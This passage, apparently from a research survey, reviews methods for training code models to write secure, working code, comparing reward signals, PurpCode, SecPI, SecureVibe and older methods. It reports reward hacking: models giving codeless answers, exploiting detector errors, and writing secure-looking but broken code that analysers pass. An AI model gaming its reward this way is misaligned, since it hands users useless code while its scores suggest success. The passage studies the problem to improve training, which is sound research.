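| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model judging code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Language model writing complete security tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With the language-model judge, the net change was zero, but there were large changes within individual programming languages. The results for each language imply that, after five rounds, six more Python tasks were secure and correct, but four fewer C++ tasks and two fewer Go tasks were. The feedback helped in one language and did harm in others, yet the judge rated the overall result as an improvement.

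CodeQL was more useful than the judge, although it had the lowest accuracy in the earlier comparison, perhaps because its rate of false alarms was lower. If a judge wrongly flags a secure program, the model rewrites code that already worked, whereas a flaw missed by an analyser leaves the program unchanged.

The models that wrote complete security tests had to state the correct result of each attack, but FALCON's attacking model doesn't have to. If the stated result was wrong, the coding model could pass the test only by breaking a correct program.

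Le and colleagues then used the signals to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Every run used the same 655 Python tasks and the reward described earlier, which averages the functional and security scores. When a run used two security signals, its security score was their average. The table gives the secure-and-correct rate on 164 other tasks, measured with tests not used in the reward.

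| Security signal | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. But when the smaller model trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its real results eventually began to fall while the reward kept rising, a pattern called reward over-optimisation. At first, the easiest way to raise the reward is to write better code, but eventually it becomes easier to exploit the signal's mistakes.

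SecCodePRM's result shows the risk of choosing a reward by its detection scores. It had classified nearly all of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly and was good at picking the best of 20 finished programs, but the model that wrote those programs had never trained against it. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing its code in response to the score, so the detector soon has to score programs unlike any it was trained or tested on.

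Combining two signals helped only when one of them was FALCON. REAL and SecCodePRM both analyse source code, so a cosmetic change might pass both. A FALCON attack that still succeeds shows that the change was only cosmetic. REAL and SecCodePRM can also flag flaws that FALCON's attacks miss. Models trained with FALCON stayed closer to their original behaviour, which fits the idea that they gained less from writing unusual code.

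FALCON's developers produced these results on one set of Python tasks, though they repeated each run three times. The main results don't include program length, so they don't show whether the weaker signals made the code more defensive, more cosmetic or both.

### What executed attacks miss

The reliability of a "secure" verdict from FALCON depends on the attacking model and the number of attack scripts. With GPT-5.4 as the attacking model and one script per task, FALCON found violations in 20% of the CWEval programs that GPT-5.4 had written. With 10 to 20 scripts, the figure was 40% and still rising. With a smaller attacking model, GPT-OSS-20B, it levelled off at 17%.

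The problem is harder during training, because generating new attacks for every program would take too much compute. Before training began, Le and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model write one set of attacks per task, based on programs from the untrained model, and they reused that set throughout. The model being trained could learn to write programs that block those attacks but remain open to others. If it wrote a program so different that the stored attacks no longer reached it, the program would count as secure for lack of evidence against it, although it might also fail its functional tests.

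The fixed rules can't detect some flaws. None of the 21 rules compares response times, so they wouldn't detect the timing flaw in the Django password function. Other flaws depend on a policy that the task description leaves out. For instance, the rule for unauthorised access can only be applied if the task specifies who may see the data.

Attacks also help less on large projects. Feedback from FALCON raised the share of solutions that were both secure and correct by about 25 points on CWEval's small functions, but by only 3 to 5 points when agents worked on the real projects in SusVibes. The attacks may have missed more flaws in those projects, or the agents may have found the flaws harder to repair. Running attacks also takes time, and the code must be able to run in isolation, which one part of a larger system can't always do.

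Le and colleagues suggest writing new attacks periodically as the model changes, so that it can't specialise in blocking the old ones. They haven't yet tested this in training.

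## Should the model write longer code, or think longer first?

A model should first think about how someone could attack the code it will write, then add whatever code is needed to prevent the attack, which may be three lines or none. But longer thinking alone isn't reliable, because models often name a danger and then write code that ignores it. Training works better when it teaches a model to find the weakness that matters for the task, though the gains vary widely between tests.

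### Thinking is separate from code length

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and this reasoning trace can be far longer than the answer. In an example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct program of 12 lines and 103 tokens. It used 2,923 of those reasoning tokens to revise code and 1,496 to choose a method. A model could also look for attacks in its reasoning trace without making the program longer. This might even make the program shorter, for example if it leads the model to use Flask's `send_from_directory`, which already checks the path.

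In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models use the space this way. They gave six open-weight models 173 tasks from CWEval and another benchmark, SecCodeBench. Of the working programs, 13% to 36% failed the security tests on CWEval and 43% to 61% failed them on SecCodeBench. Even when the reasoning trace mentioned security or vulnerabilities, 5% to 61% of the programs were insecure, depending on the model and benchmark.

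In one task, a model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Its early reasoning listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid, but the check it then drafted looked only for slashes and empty text. The model reviewed the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it unchanged. An attacker who enters `evil.com#` can therefore send the program to `evil.com`, because a web address's host name ends at the `#`.

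The models usually finished a draft well before the end of the trace and then kept thinking. On CWEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an average of 6,028 more tokens after its draft, and 20.5% of its working programs were insecure. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote only 217 more, and 13.2% of its working programs were insecure. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that a longer review is useless, but the length of the review alone doesn't determine how secure the code is.

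A specific warning from outside the model helped much more. Han and colleagues ran an analyser on each statement as the model drafted it, and inserted a short warning into the trace when a rule matched. They tested two models on tasks where the models had otherwise written vulnerable code, and the share of runs that ended in secure, working code rose from under 15% to between 73% and 98%. They had calibrated the rules on a corpus of code beforehand, and an analyser without the right rule would help less.

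*Compared to What?* (2026) tested how reasoning affects the security of code that configures servers and cloud services. Models' built-in thinking mode improved the study's security measure by 13.2%, while an instruction to think step by step made no clear difference. But on simple tasks the thinking mode used a median of 29 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long reasoning.

### PurpCode: learning rules, then practising them

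*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to go through security rules before writing code. Training begins with rule learning, in which the model receives a request along with rules for the weaknesses that the request is likely to cause, and good and bad examples of each. If the request is to load a file in YAML, a common settings format, the reasoning should point out the danger of `yaml.load` and choose `yaml.safe_load`, which is five characters longer. The model writes eight answers, and automatic checks select one that passes. Fine-tuning on the selected answers leaves out the detailed rules and keeps only a short safety reminder, so the model has to recall the rules itself.

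Liu and colleagues then trained the model using reinforcement learning with GRPO on 78,000 security prompts, mixed with ordinary programming tasks, security questions and requests for help with cyberattacks. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser checked the code's security. The model soon learned to avoid insecure code by giving answers without code, similar to the empty programs in Yao and colleagues' early experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward of 1 only to answers that contained code and passed the analyser. Refusals got 0.8, because some requests are malicious, and vulnerable code got 0.

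The table shows the results for a version with 14 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: secure | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval: secure | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval, Python tasks: secure and correct | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The large gains are on tests that score code with an analyser and don't check whether it works. CyberSecEval's scores here come from CodeGuru, which also supplied the reward. On CWEval, which requires working code, adding reinforcement learning to rule learning did not improve the score. The CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, which would mean the whole training process raised the score by one task.

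The main model, with 32 billion parameters, wrote secure code on 94.8% of CodeLMSec's tasks, while the best competitor, Qwen3-32B, reached 78.1%. Liu and colleagues gave every model general safety rules in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), so the results don't show how the models behave when nobody mentions security.

### SecPI: reasoning about security without a reminder

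*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) targets that case. In one example, a function welcomes a user by name on a web page. The reasoning model QwQ 32B inserted the name as typed, so any script in the name would run in the browser. When told to write secure code, the model removed the spaces around the name, which doesn't stop the attack. After SecPI training, it went through the possible weaknesses without being told to write secure code, found the right one and converted the special characters into harmless text.

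The training has three steps:

1. A language model searches a public collection of programming problems for ones whose solutions could contain a weakness. It found 1,327, all in Python.
2. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, solves each problem. Its prompt tells it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft working code, and then check and revise the draft.
3. Fine-tuning trains the target model to produce R1's reasoning and solution from the problem alone, without R1's special prompt.

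Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $100, including the cost of the traces. The table gives the secure-and-correct rates on CWEval and BaxBench, and the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming.

| Model | CWEval | CWEval with a reminder, no training | CWEval after SecPI | BaxBench, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
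| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 54.1% | 62.2% | 18.4%, 22.0% | 59.4%, 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 41.8% | 54.1% | 15.7%, 17.3% | 53.2%, 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 31.1% | 37.1% | 7.3%, 9.3% | 52.0%, 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 8.1%, 10.1% | 53.8%, 55.3% |

(The models did so badly on BaxBench at first that Wang and colleagues taught them its format before measuring either figure.)

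SecPI beat a reminder on CWEval for all four models. The gains on whole web backends were much smaller, and two models lost about seven points on LiveCodeBench. On CWEval, the secure share of QwQ's working programs rose from 57.5% to 87.5%, but the results imply that the share of its programs that worked fell from about 84% to 71%.

QwQ's traces on CWEval suggest why the training helped more than a reminder. The reminder raised the share of traces that mentioned security from 45.5% to 67.7%, but the share containing a keyword for the relevant weakness rose only from 14.5% to 21.7%. After training, every trace mentioned security and 51.8% contained a keyword for the relevant weakness.

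The search for the weakness seems to be the part worth teaching. Wang and colleagues also made traces by telling R1 which CWEs applied to each problem. Listing those CWEs in an untrained model's prompt gave the best results of any prompt they tried, but training on these traces worked much worse than training on traces in which R1 had to find the weaknesses itself. They explain that R1 treated the CWEs as given requirements and skipped the analysis, so the other model had no examples of it to learn from.

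Much of the necessary knowledge was already in the model. When QwQ trained on traces it had written itself with the special prompt, its CWEval rate rose by 8.6 points, compared with 14.0 when it trained on R1's traces. The four models also gained between 4.5 and 14.0 points on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, languages that were not in the training data.

Wang and colleagues also measured a secure-and-correct rate of only 30.9% on CWEval for PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model. This doesn't prove its training method is worse, because it started from a non-reasoning model and its security training concentrated on Python.

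### What secure agents did differently

PurpCode and SecPI train a model to write a single answer, but an agent can also read a project, run its code and write tests. *SecureVibe* examines which of these activities go with secure results. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B the same agent software and the feature requests from SusVibes. They then used a language model to label three kinds of activity in runs that had produced working features:

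- Security planning means identifying a risk and deciding what to do about it.
- Security coding means adding a protection to the program.
- Security testing means writing or running a check for a security problem.

On tasks that both agents completed, Qwen was less than half as likely as the other agent to plan and test for the vulnerability that the task's hidden tests check for.

Relevance also mattered within GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs. Across its 166 working solutions, passing the security tests had a correlation of 0.29 with planning for the actual vulnerability, 0.47 with coding a protection against it, and 0.20 with testing for it. The correlation with all security testing, relevant or not, was −0.19. This doesn't necessarily mean that irrelevant tests do harm, since difficult tasks may prompt more testing. The correlation for coding is also less impressive than it looks, because adding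 a protection against the actual vulnerability is almost the same as writing a secure solution.

### Four training tasks

The researchers turned these activities into training tasks for Qwen 3.5 35B. In functionality-focused coding, the agent builds a feature from an ordinary request. Security-focused coding adds the name or description of the weakness to avoid. In security planning, the agent gets a feature request and a list of CWEs and picks the ones the feature is likely to cause. For the download function, the right choice would be path traversal. In security testing, the agent is given the weakness and writes a test that the secure version passes and the vulnerable version fails, such as one that requests `../../etc/passwd`.

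A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, produced the examples. The researchers kept a coding run only if its result passed both functional and security tests. The final mixture had 505 ordinary coding runs, 938 security-focused ones, 95 planning examples and 110 tests.

The tasks came from two collections. In PatchEval-Gen, the model implements features in real projects, as in SusVibes, and in AutoBaxBench it writes web backends, as in BaxBench. The table gives averages over three runs.

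| Training | PatchEval-Gen: works | Secure and correct | AutoBaxBench: works | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Copying secure runs only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| Mixture of functional and security examples | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| All four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Four tasks, then reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
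| Four tasks, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

**Training the model only to copy secure runs lowered its secure-and-correct rate on PatchEval-Gen by 4 points**, although every run it copied had ended in secure, working code. The model completed more features, but the secure share of its working solutions fell from 23% to 15%. The researchers think it learned to build features without learning to look for risks. That is plausible, because an agent spends most of a run reading files, editing and fixing errors, and the decision that makes the code secure may take only a few tokens.

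On AutoBaxBench, the same training raised the rate by more than nine points. Copying may work better there because the same defences keep recurring. AutoBaxBench covers 9 kinds of weakness in 560 tasks, while PatchEval-Gen covers 39 in 200.

Adding planning and testing gave better results on both collections than the similarly sized mixture without them, but the four tasks alone didn't bring the PatchEval-Gen score back to its original 13.3%. The scores in the bottom two rows may come from tasks used in training. The researchers describe them as held-out results, but they also list 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks as material for these later stages of training, and the table's scores come from sets of exactly those sizes.

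### A reward for the finished work

The reinforcement-learning stage scores only the result, regardless of how long the code or the reasoning is. A run gets −1 if it produces no valid patch (a set of changes to the project), −0.75 if the patch can't be applied, and −0.5 if the functional tests fail, even when the code is secure. A working but insecure solution gets 0.5, and one that passes both the functional and security tests gets 1.

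This reward stops the model from scoring well with secure but useless code, but the model learns little about security when secure solutions are rare. For example, a group of eight runs might have one secure solution, four that work but are insecure, and three that fail, which is close to Qwen's record on PatchEval-Gen. The average reward is 0.19. GRPO gives the secure run an advantage of +1.46, but each insecure working run also gets +0.56, so training makes all five more probable. If all eight runs work but are insecure, they get equal rewards and the researchers discard the group.

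The figures fit this explanation. About 30% of the training runs on AutoBaxBench earned the full reward, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen, where reinforcement learning helped less.

### Hints that only the teacher can see

The other method, hint-guided self-distillation, gives the model information about security even when every run fails. Two copies of the same model take part. The student works from the ordinary request $x$, and the teacher sees a version $\tilde{x}$ that also contains security hints. The student writes the whole run $y$, which has $T$ tokens, and training reduces the difference between the two copies' predictions for each next token. For one run, the loss is

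$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D\bigl(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}),\; P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and only the student's side changes. Suppose the student has written the first three lines of the download function and gives `return` a probability of 0.8. The teacher, having read that visitors may send `../../etc/passwd`, might give `path` a probability of 0.9. Training then moves the student towards `path` at the exact point where the check belongs. (In the actual experiments, the researchers combined this loss with the tiered reward.)

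GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints at four levels of detail. The first level names the kinds of weakness, the second adds the property that must hold, and the third adds a way to verify it. The fourth includes concrete attack inputs and the secure response to them. Naming the kinds of weakness barely improved security, but the most detailed hints helped considerably. The researchers conclude that the hard part is working out how a general kind of weakness becomes a specific threat to the code being written.

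This is compatible with SecPI, where telling the teacher about the weakness made the training worse. In that experiment the teacher, R1, wrote the traces, so any analysis it skipped was also missing from the training data. In SecureVibe, the student writes its own run without hints and has to find the defence itself.

### Results on other tasks and unfamiliar weaknesses

SusVibes and BaxBench are the better test, since neither supplied training tasks. On BaxBench, the reinforcement-learning version of SecureVibe did best, raising the secure-and-correct rate by 6.9 points. The version with hints did best on SusVibes and gained an average of 4.8 points across the two benchmarks. Security training didn't weaken general programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 general software-engineering tasks, the original model solved 60.9%, and the three SecureVibe versions solved between 63.4% and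 65.0%.

The researchers also picked out tasks with CWE numbers that didn't appear in the training data:

| Version | SusVibes, 78 tasks: works | Secure and correct | BaxBench, 140 tasks: works | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.4% | 10.7% |
| Four tasks | 30.8% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| With hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |

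On SusVibes, hints raised the number of secure and correct solutions from 6 to 15. Part of that gain came from completing more features, but the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from 38% to 50%. On BaxBench, that share stayed at 34% with hints, so all of the improvement came from writing more programs that worked. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 45%.

A weakness with a new CWE number can still resemble a familiar one. Unsafe file upload, one of the three unfamiliar weaknesses in BaxBench, resembles path traversal, which appeared often in the training data. Hints worked especially well for both, probably because they could describe the defence in detail: resolving the path, considering symbolic links and staying inside the allowed folder.

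### Why more turns don't mean more security

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues found that working solutions usually took about as many turns whether they were secure or not. Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure-and-correct rate and used the fewest turns, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many.

In one run, Kimi-K3 worked carefully but missed a security flaw. It had to rebuild a feature that imports YAML files from an uploaded archive. It read eleven files for context, wrote the code and tested it with 27 of its own checks, which grew to 33 after it found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the default YAML loader, which lets an uploaded file create objects the program was not meant to allow. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol avoided the flaw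 by using the library's safe loader, which needs hardly any extra code.

The finding about turns doesn't rule out a benefit from security testing. Hard tasks may take more turns and also be harder to secure, and these agents weren't following a routine of attacking their own code. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest training agents to build a feature, test its security and then repair it, which is close to what SecureVibe does.

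Extra tokens therefore seem most useful when the model uses them to find a specific attack and check the code against it. Rewarding longer reasoning would repeat the mistake of rewarding longer code, since a model could fill its trace with the names of weaknesses. After SecPI training, all of QwQ's CWEval traces mentioned security, yet one in eight of its working programs was still insecure. Wang and colleagues suggest using the quality of the reasoning as a reward in future work. That reward would also need to depend on whether the code contains the defence the reasoning describes.

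None of the three training studies compares using a fixed number of tokens for reasoning with using the same number for code. Reasoning can't fully replace code, because however long a model thinks about path traversal, the four-line download function stays open to attack until the model adds the check or calls a function that contains one.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Microsoft Research staff helped develop SecureVibe, and members of Alibaba's Qwen Team helped propose training agents to test and repair their own code. These publications aren't evidence that either company uses the methods in its products.

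OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), on the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, describes specialised safety training for harmful tasks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). Such training is meant to stop a model from helping or obeying attackers, which is a different goal from writing secure code by default. A model could refuse every malicious request and still leave the path check out of an ordinary download function.

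## What does security training cost in working code?

Security training can lower a code model's functionality score by a third or hardly at all, depending on the method. Methods that train on pairs of secure and insecure code have lowered it the most. Their original evaluations mostly missed the drop because they tested security and function on different tasks. Training with rewards that score the same program on both security and function has reduced functionality only slightly, except in very small models.

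### Three methods on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder and ProSec, two methods that train on pairs. They gave each trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the same tasks from CyberSecEval and CWEval, and scored every program for security and functionality. The last two columns show averages across the two benchmarks.

| Training | CyberSecEval: secure | Function | CWEval: secure | Function | Average function | Average ESR |
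|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 54.3 | 33.6 | 60.2 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| ProSec | 69.3 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 48.6 | 37.15 | 20.53 |
| SafeCoder | 67.9 | 39.4 | 19.5 | 41.3 | 40.35 | 20.15 |
| SecCoderX | 69.4 | 56.5 | 38.7 | 56.1 | 56.31 | 35.82 |

ProSec and SafeCoder both made the model look safer on CyberSecEval but lowered its Effective Safety Rate (ESR) by more than a third. CyberSecEval checks code with an analyser, which can pass a program that does nothing. CWEval runs the code, so a program that doesn't build fails the security tests as well as the functional ones. Both methods lowered the model's security and functionality scores on CWEval.

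The averages flatter SecCoderX a little. On CWEval's functional tests, its score fell by four points, and its ESR rose only from 32.9 to 34.3. Its functionality improved on CyberSecEval, but there a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the programs. (Wu and colleagues checked 50 of these grades by hand and agreed with the vast majority.)

With CodeLlama-7B, SecCoderX raised both the security and functionality scores on CWEval, but the ESR fell from 19.0 to 18.1. This can happen if some programs become safer and others become more functional, but no more programs than before are both secure and functional.

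Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, which may have put ProSec at a disadvantage. ProSec normally trains a model on that model's own mistakes, but its creators hadn't released a version of this Qwen model, so Wu and colleagues trained one on pairs made for CodeLlama. This mismatch can't explain the whole loss, because ProSec also cut CodeLlama's functionality score from 39.4 to 20.7.

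### Why the original papers found almost no loss

SafeCoder improved security "without sacrificing utility", according to He and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues found that ProSec slightly improved ordinary programming ability. Both groups measured programming ability on general problems and security on separate prompts.

CodeLlama solved 26.0% of the problems in HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, at the first attempt both before and after ProSec training. But its functionality score on security-sensitive tasks roughly halved. General problems are a poor test of this damage because they seldom call for the kind of code that security training changes.

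A first-attempt score can also miss a loss on general problems. CodeLlama solved 57.3% of HumanEval+ before ProSec and 34.8% afterwards when it had ten attempts per problem. Its answers had probably become less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

He et al. and Wu et al. report different results for SafeCoder partly because they used different baselines. He et al. compared a model fine-tuned on ordinary requests with one fine-tuned on the same requests plus security pairs. This isolates the effect of the pairs, which lowered first-attempt HumanEval scores in all six models by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Wu et al. compared SafeCoder with Qwen's own finished model, so their figure also includes any harm from SafeCoder's ordinary training examples.

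Those examples may account for much of the drop in correctness. On HumanEval+, SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's score from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered Qwen's from 79.9% to 62.1%. The same ordinary data could improve a weak model but harm a stronger one that had already learned from better data.

Before measuring security, He and colleagues also removed programs that they couldn't parse or compile. That makes sense because the analyser needs valid code, but it means a model can write more broken programs without lowering its security score.

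Researchers often test security and functionality separately. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) generates its training examples automatically and takes its functional scores from HumanEval and a similar set of general problems. *CoGate* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks don't test whether the code still works.

### A higher safety rate with fewer useful programs

Results from Yao and colleagues show what separate scores can hide. They tested SafeCoder on SafeSQL, their set of 85 database tasks, using a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. Their published percentages correspond to these numbers of programs:

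| Program | Before SafeCoder | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 50 | 37 |
| Works but is insecure | 5 | 3 |
| Secure but doesn't work | 25 | 39 |
| Neither | 5 | 6 |

The number of secure programs rose from 75 to 76, which raised the safety rate from 88.2% to 89.4%. But the share of programs that were both secure and correct fell from 58.8% to 43.5%.

The share of working programs that were secure rose from 50 out of 55 (91%) to 37 out of 40 (93%) after training. Huang and colleagues report this measure for DeepGuard, and Farinha uses it for web applications. It shows how likely a working program is to be secure, but not how often the model writes a working program. Here, the trained model wrote two fewer insecure working programs, but also thirteen fewer secure ones.

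The loss didn't occur on Yao and colleagues' other set of security tasks, where SafeCoder raised the number of programs that were both secure and correct from 18 to 23 out of 164.

### Testing older methods again

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four methods, checking whether the same programs were secure and whether they worked. SVEN and SafeCoder involve training, while CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks tokens and PromSec rewrites the request.

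The study used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with functional tests. An extended version of the security benchmark SecCodePLT has 1,201 tasks but needed new functional tests, so Dai and colleagues had a language model propose inputs, then ran the reference solutions on them to get the right outputs. They counted a program as secure only if three analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) all found no issues.

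On BigCodeBench, both training methods lowered the share of outputs that were both secure and correct. On the other set of tasks, almost no method raised that share, although the tasks were so hard that even GPT-4o fully solved only 8.7% of them.

The security scores depended heavily on the analyser. After SafeCoder training, CodeQL rated 98.8% of Qwen's BigCodeBench programs secure, compared with 74.8% for Bandit and 65.4% for Bearer. CodeQL had also passed nearly all the untrained model's programs, so its score could hardly improve. In a sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable. CodeQL caught two of them, Bandit three and Bearer nine, so code that passes all three can still be unsafe.

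They then followed individual tasks to see what had happened to the working programs. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on BigCodeBench, their percentages imply that the model wrote 146 programs that worked but were insecure before SVEN training. After the training, its programs for 69 of these tasks passed the analysers but no longer worked. Manual inspection showed that the model had left out the vulnerable code in 52 of the 69. In six others it wrote nonsense, such as the word "task" over and over.

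SafeCoder did this on only 20 of the 146 tasks, and the model had left out the vulnerable code in 12 of them. Another five still contained a vulnerability that the analysers had missed.

Much of the damage was on tasks where the untrained model had already written secure, working code. It had written 222 such programs. On those tasks, SafeCoder produced 63 programs that were secure but broken, and SVEN produced 132. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because a model that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt even without training. But the overall rates also fell, so chance can't explain all of the failures.

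Dai and colleagues also propose a score, SAFE, that is stricter than the ESR towards code that only partly works. For one program it is

$$s \cdot \frac{e^{p} - 1}{e - 1}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if not, and $p$ is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.38 instead of the ESR's 0.50. The download function that refuses every request passes a quarter of its tests, so it gets 0.17 instead of 0.25.

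The study covers only Python functions and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is better evidence about these methods than about what current models would lose in working code.

### How working code breaks

Fine-tuning can make a model lose knowledge, whether or not the new examples concern security. He and colleagues measured CodeLlama on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell from 39.8% to 27.1% after fine-tuning on ordinary programming requests alone, and to 28.6% when they added security pairs.

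Adding the right ordinary examples helps a model keep its ability to write working code. Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3 on SafeCoder's pairs, then repeated the training with some of ProSec's ordinary pairs added. The share of programming problems the model solved rose from 43.4% to 46.1%, while the share of vulnerable programs rose only from 33.1% to 34.4%.

A reward that a useless program can satisfy, like the security-only reward in Yao and colleagues' early experiments, can teach a model to write code that does little. This is hard to notice when security and functionality are measured on separate test sets. A developer who chose between trained versions by their analyser scores could pick the one whose code does the least.

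Security checks can also be too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* gives several examples from CWEval. The methods it compares change the prompt or the process without further training, but a trained model could make the same mistakes.

One task was to write a function that lists the files in a folder. A program written with an automatically optimised prompt rejected every absolute path, such as `/tmp/reports`, although the task allowed them. All five attempts with that prompt passed the security tests, but only one passed the functional tests. Another task was to allow redirects only within `example.com`. The model's check for lookalike addresses compared the wrong part of the name, so it also rejected the valid address `music.example.com`.

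Advice about the wrong weakness can also make code less likely to work. In a JavaScript task about unsafely loading stored objects, the researchers' method added information about path traversal to the request. The number of working programs fell from 15 to 4 out of 20, though other changes to the process may have contributed.

Such failures can cancel out the gain in security. One method in the study, CodeGuarder, adds examples of vulnerable and repaired code to the request. Averaged over four open-weight models, it raised the security pass rate from 54.2% to 59.6% but lowered the functional pass rate from 73.0% to 60.1%. The share of programs that passed both barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.9%.

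Secure code sometimes fails functional tests because of flaws in the tests. Farinha had Claude write applications from a security manual, and one would not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key of only 11 characters. Others rejected made-up card numbers that failed the standard checksum. Farinha later replaced such test values with ones based on cited sources. The number of secure and correct applications written to the manual's requirements then rose from 15 to 20 out of 28 in one web framework, and from 16 to 19 in another. Farinha designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the original test, but it suggests that part of the measured loss would not have affected users.

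One strict check can also fail a whole task while hardly changing the average. In Farinha's other experiment, with 59 short Python tasks, the requirements reduced the number of programs passing every functional test from 25 to 20, but the share of individual tests passed fell only from 69.7% to 68.5%. A score that gives partial credit, such as the ESR, would show little of this loss.

### Does security have to cost functionality?

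Most security fixes don't require a loss of function, as CWEval's secure solutions show. It is harder to say whether a model can learn to write such solutions without getting worse at something else.

SecureVibe and the combined reward from Yao and colleagues both increased the number of working programs and the number of secure ones. But comparing a trained model with an untrained one can hide a loss of working code, because training on functional tests alone would also have made more programs work. For a fairer comparison, the table shows how many of 164 security-sensitive tasks each of Yao and colleagues' models solved after training with a reward for function only and after training with the combined reward.

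| Model size (parameters) | Works: function only | Works: combined | Works and secure: function only | Works and secure: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 120 | 96 | 14 | 65 |
| 3 billion | 126 | 121 | 34 | 99 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 124 | 47 | 101 |

Adding security to the reward led the two larger models to write four or five fewer working programs and more than 50 more secure ones. The smallest model lost many more working programs, perhaps because it had too little capacity to learn both goals well. Yao and colleagues' analyser probably inflates the security gains, but the counts of working programs come from independent functional tests.

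The security signal also affects how much working code a model loses through security training. When Yao and colleagues used security tests in the reward instead of their analyser, the largest model wrote working code for only 104 tasks, 20 fewer than with the analyser.

SVEN's trade-off also seems to come from its design. He and colleagues tried eight settings for how closely SVEN's training holds the model to its original behaviour, and found that security generally rose as functional correctness fell. With the same security data, SafeCoder did better than SVEN on both measures. SafeCoder also trains on ordinary examples, which teach the model to write working code, while SVEN only tries to keep the model's original behaviour from changing.

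Yu and colleagues call security and functionality "synergistic". When they used their detector, SecCodePRM, to guide the choice of code on CWEval, functional success rose by 11.09% and the rate of secure and correct code rose by 12.98%. This is good evidence that secure programs are often better in other ways. But it doesn't show that security training preserves a model's ability to write working code, because selecting code doesn't change the model.

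Asking a model for secure code, without training it, also makes its code work less often. Wang and colleagues found that security instructions in the prompt lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, which tests ordinary programming, by 4.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. The self-evaluation study found a similar tradeoff with a newer model. It ran the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 CWEval tasks, asking either for working code or for code that was both working and secure. Adding the security request raised the security pass rate from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the functional pass rate from 94.2% to 88.8%. The secure-and-correct rate rose by only about one point.

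Functional tests can recover much of the functionality that strict checks break. The same study's method, SecGent, writes a functional test and a security test before the program, then repairs the program if either test fails. It accepts a repair only if one result improves and the other doesn't get worse. Repairs made 71 programs both secure and correct, and 66 of those had been failing CWEval's functional tests. The generated tests are sometimes wrong, and 11 programs that had been both secure and correct no longer were after repair. Still, these results support training with a reward that tests programs on ordinary inputs as well as attacks.

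### Tokens, running time and reading

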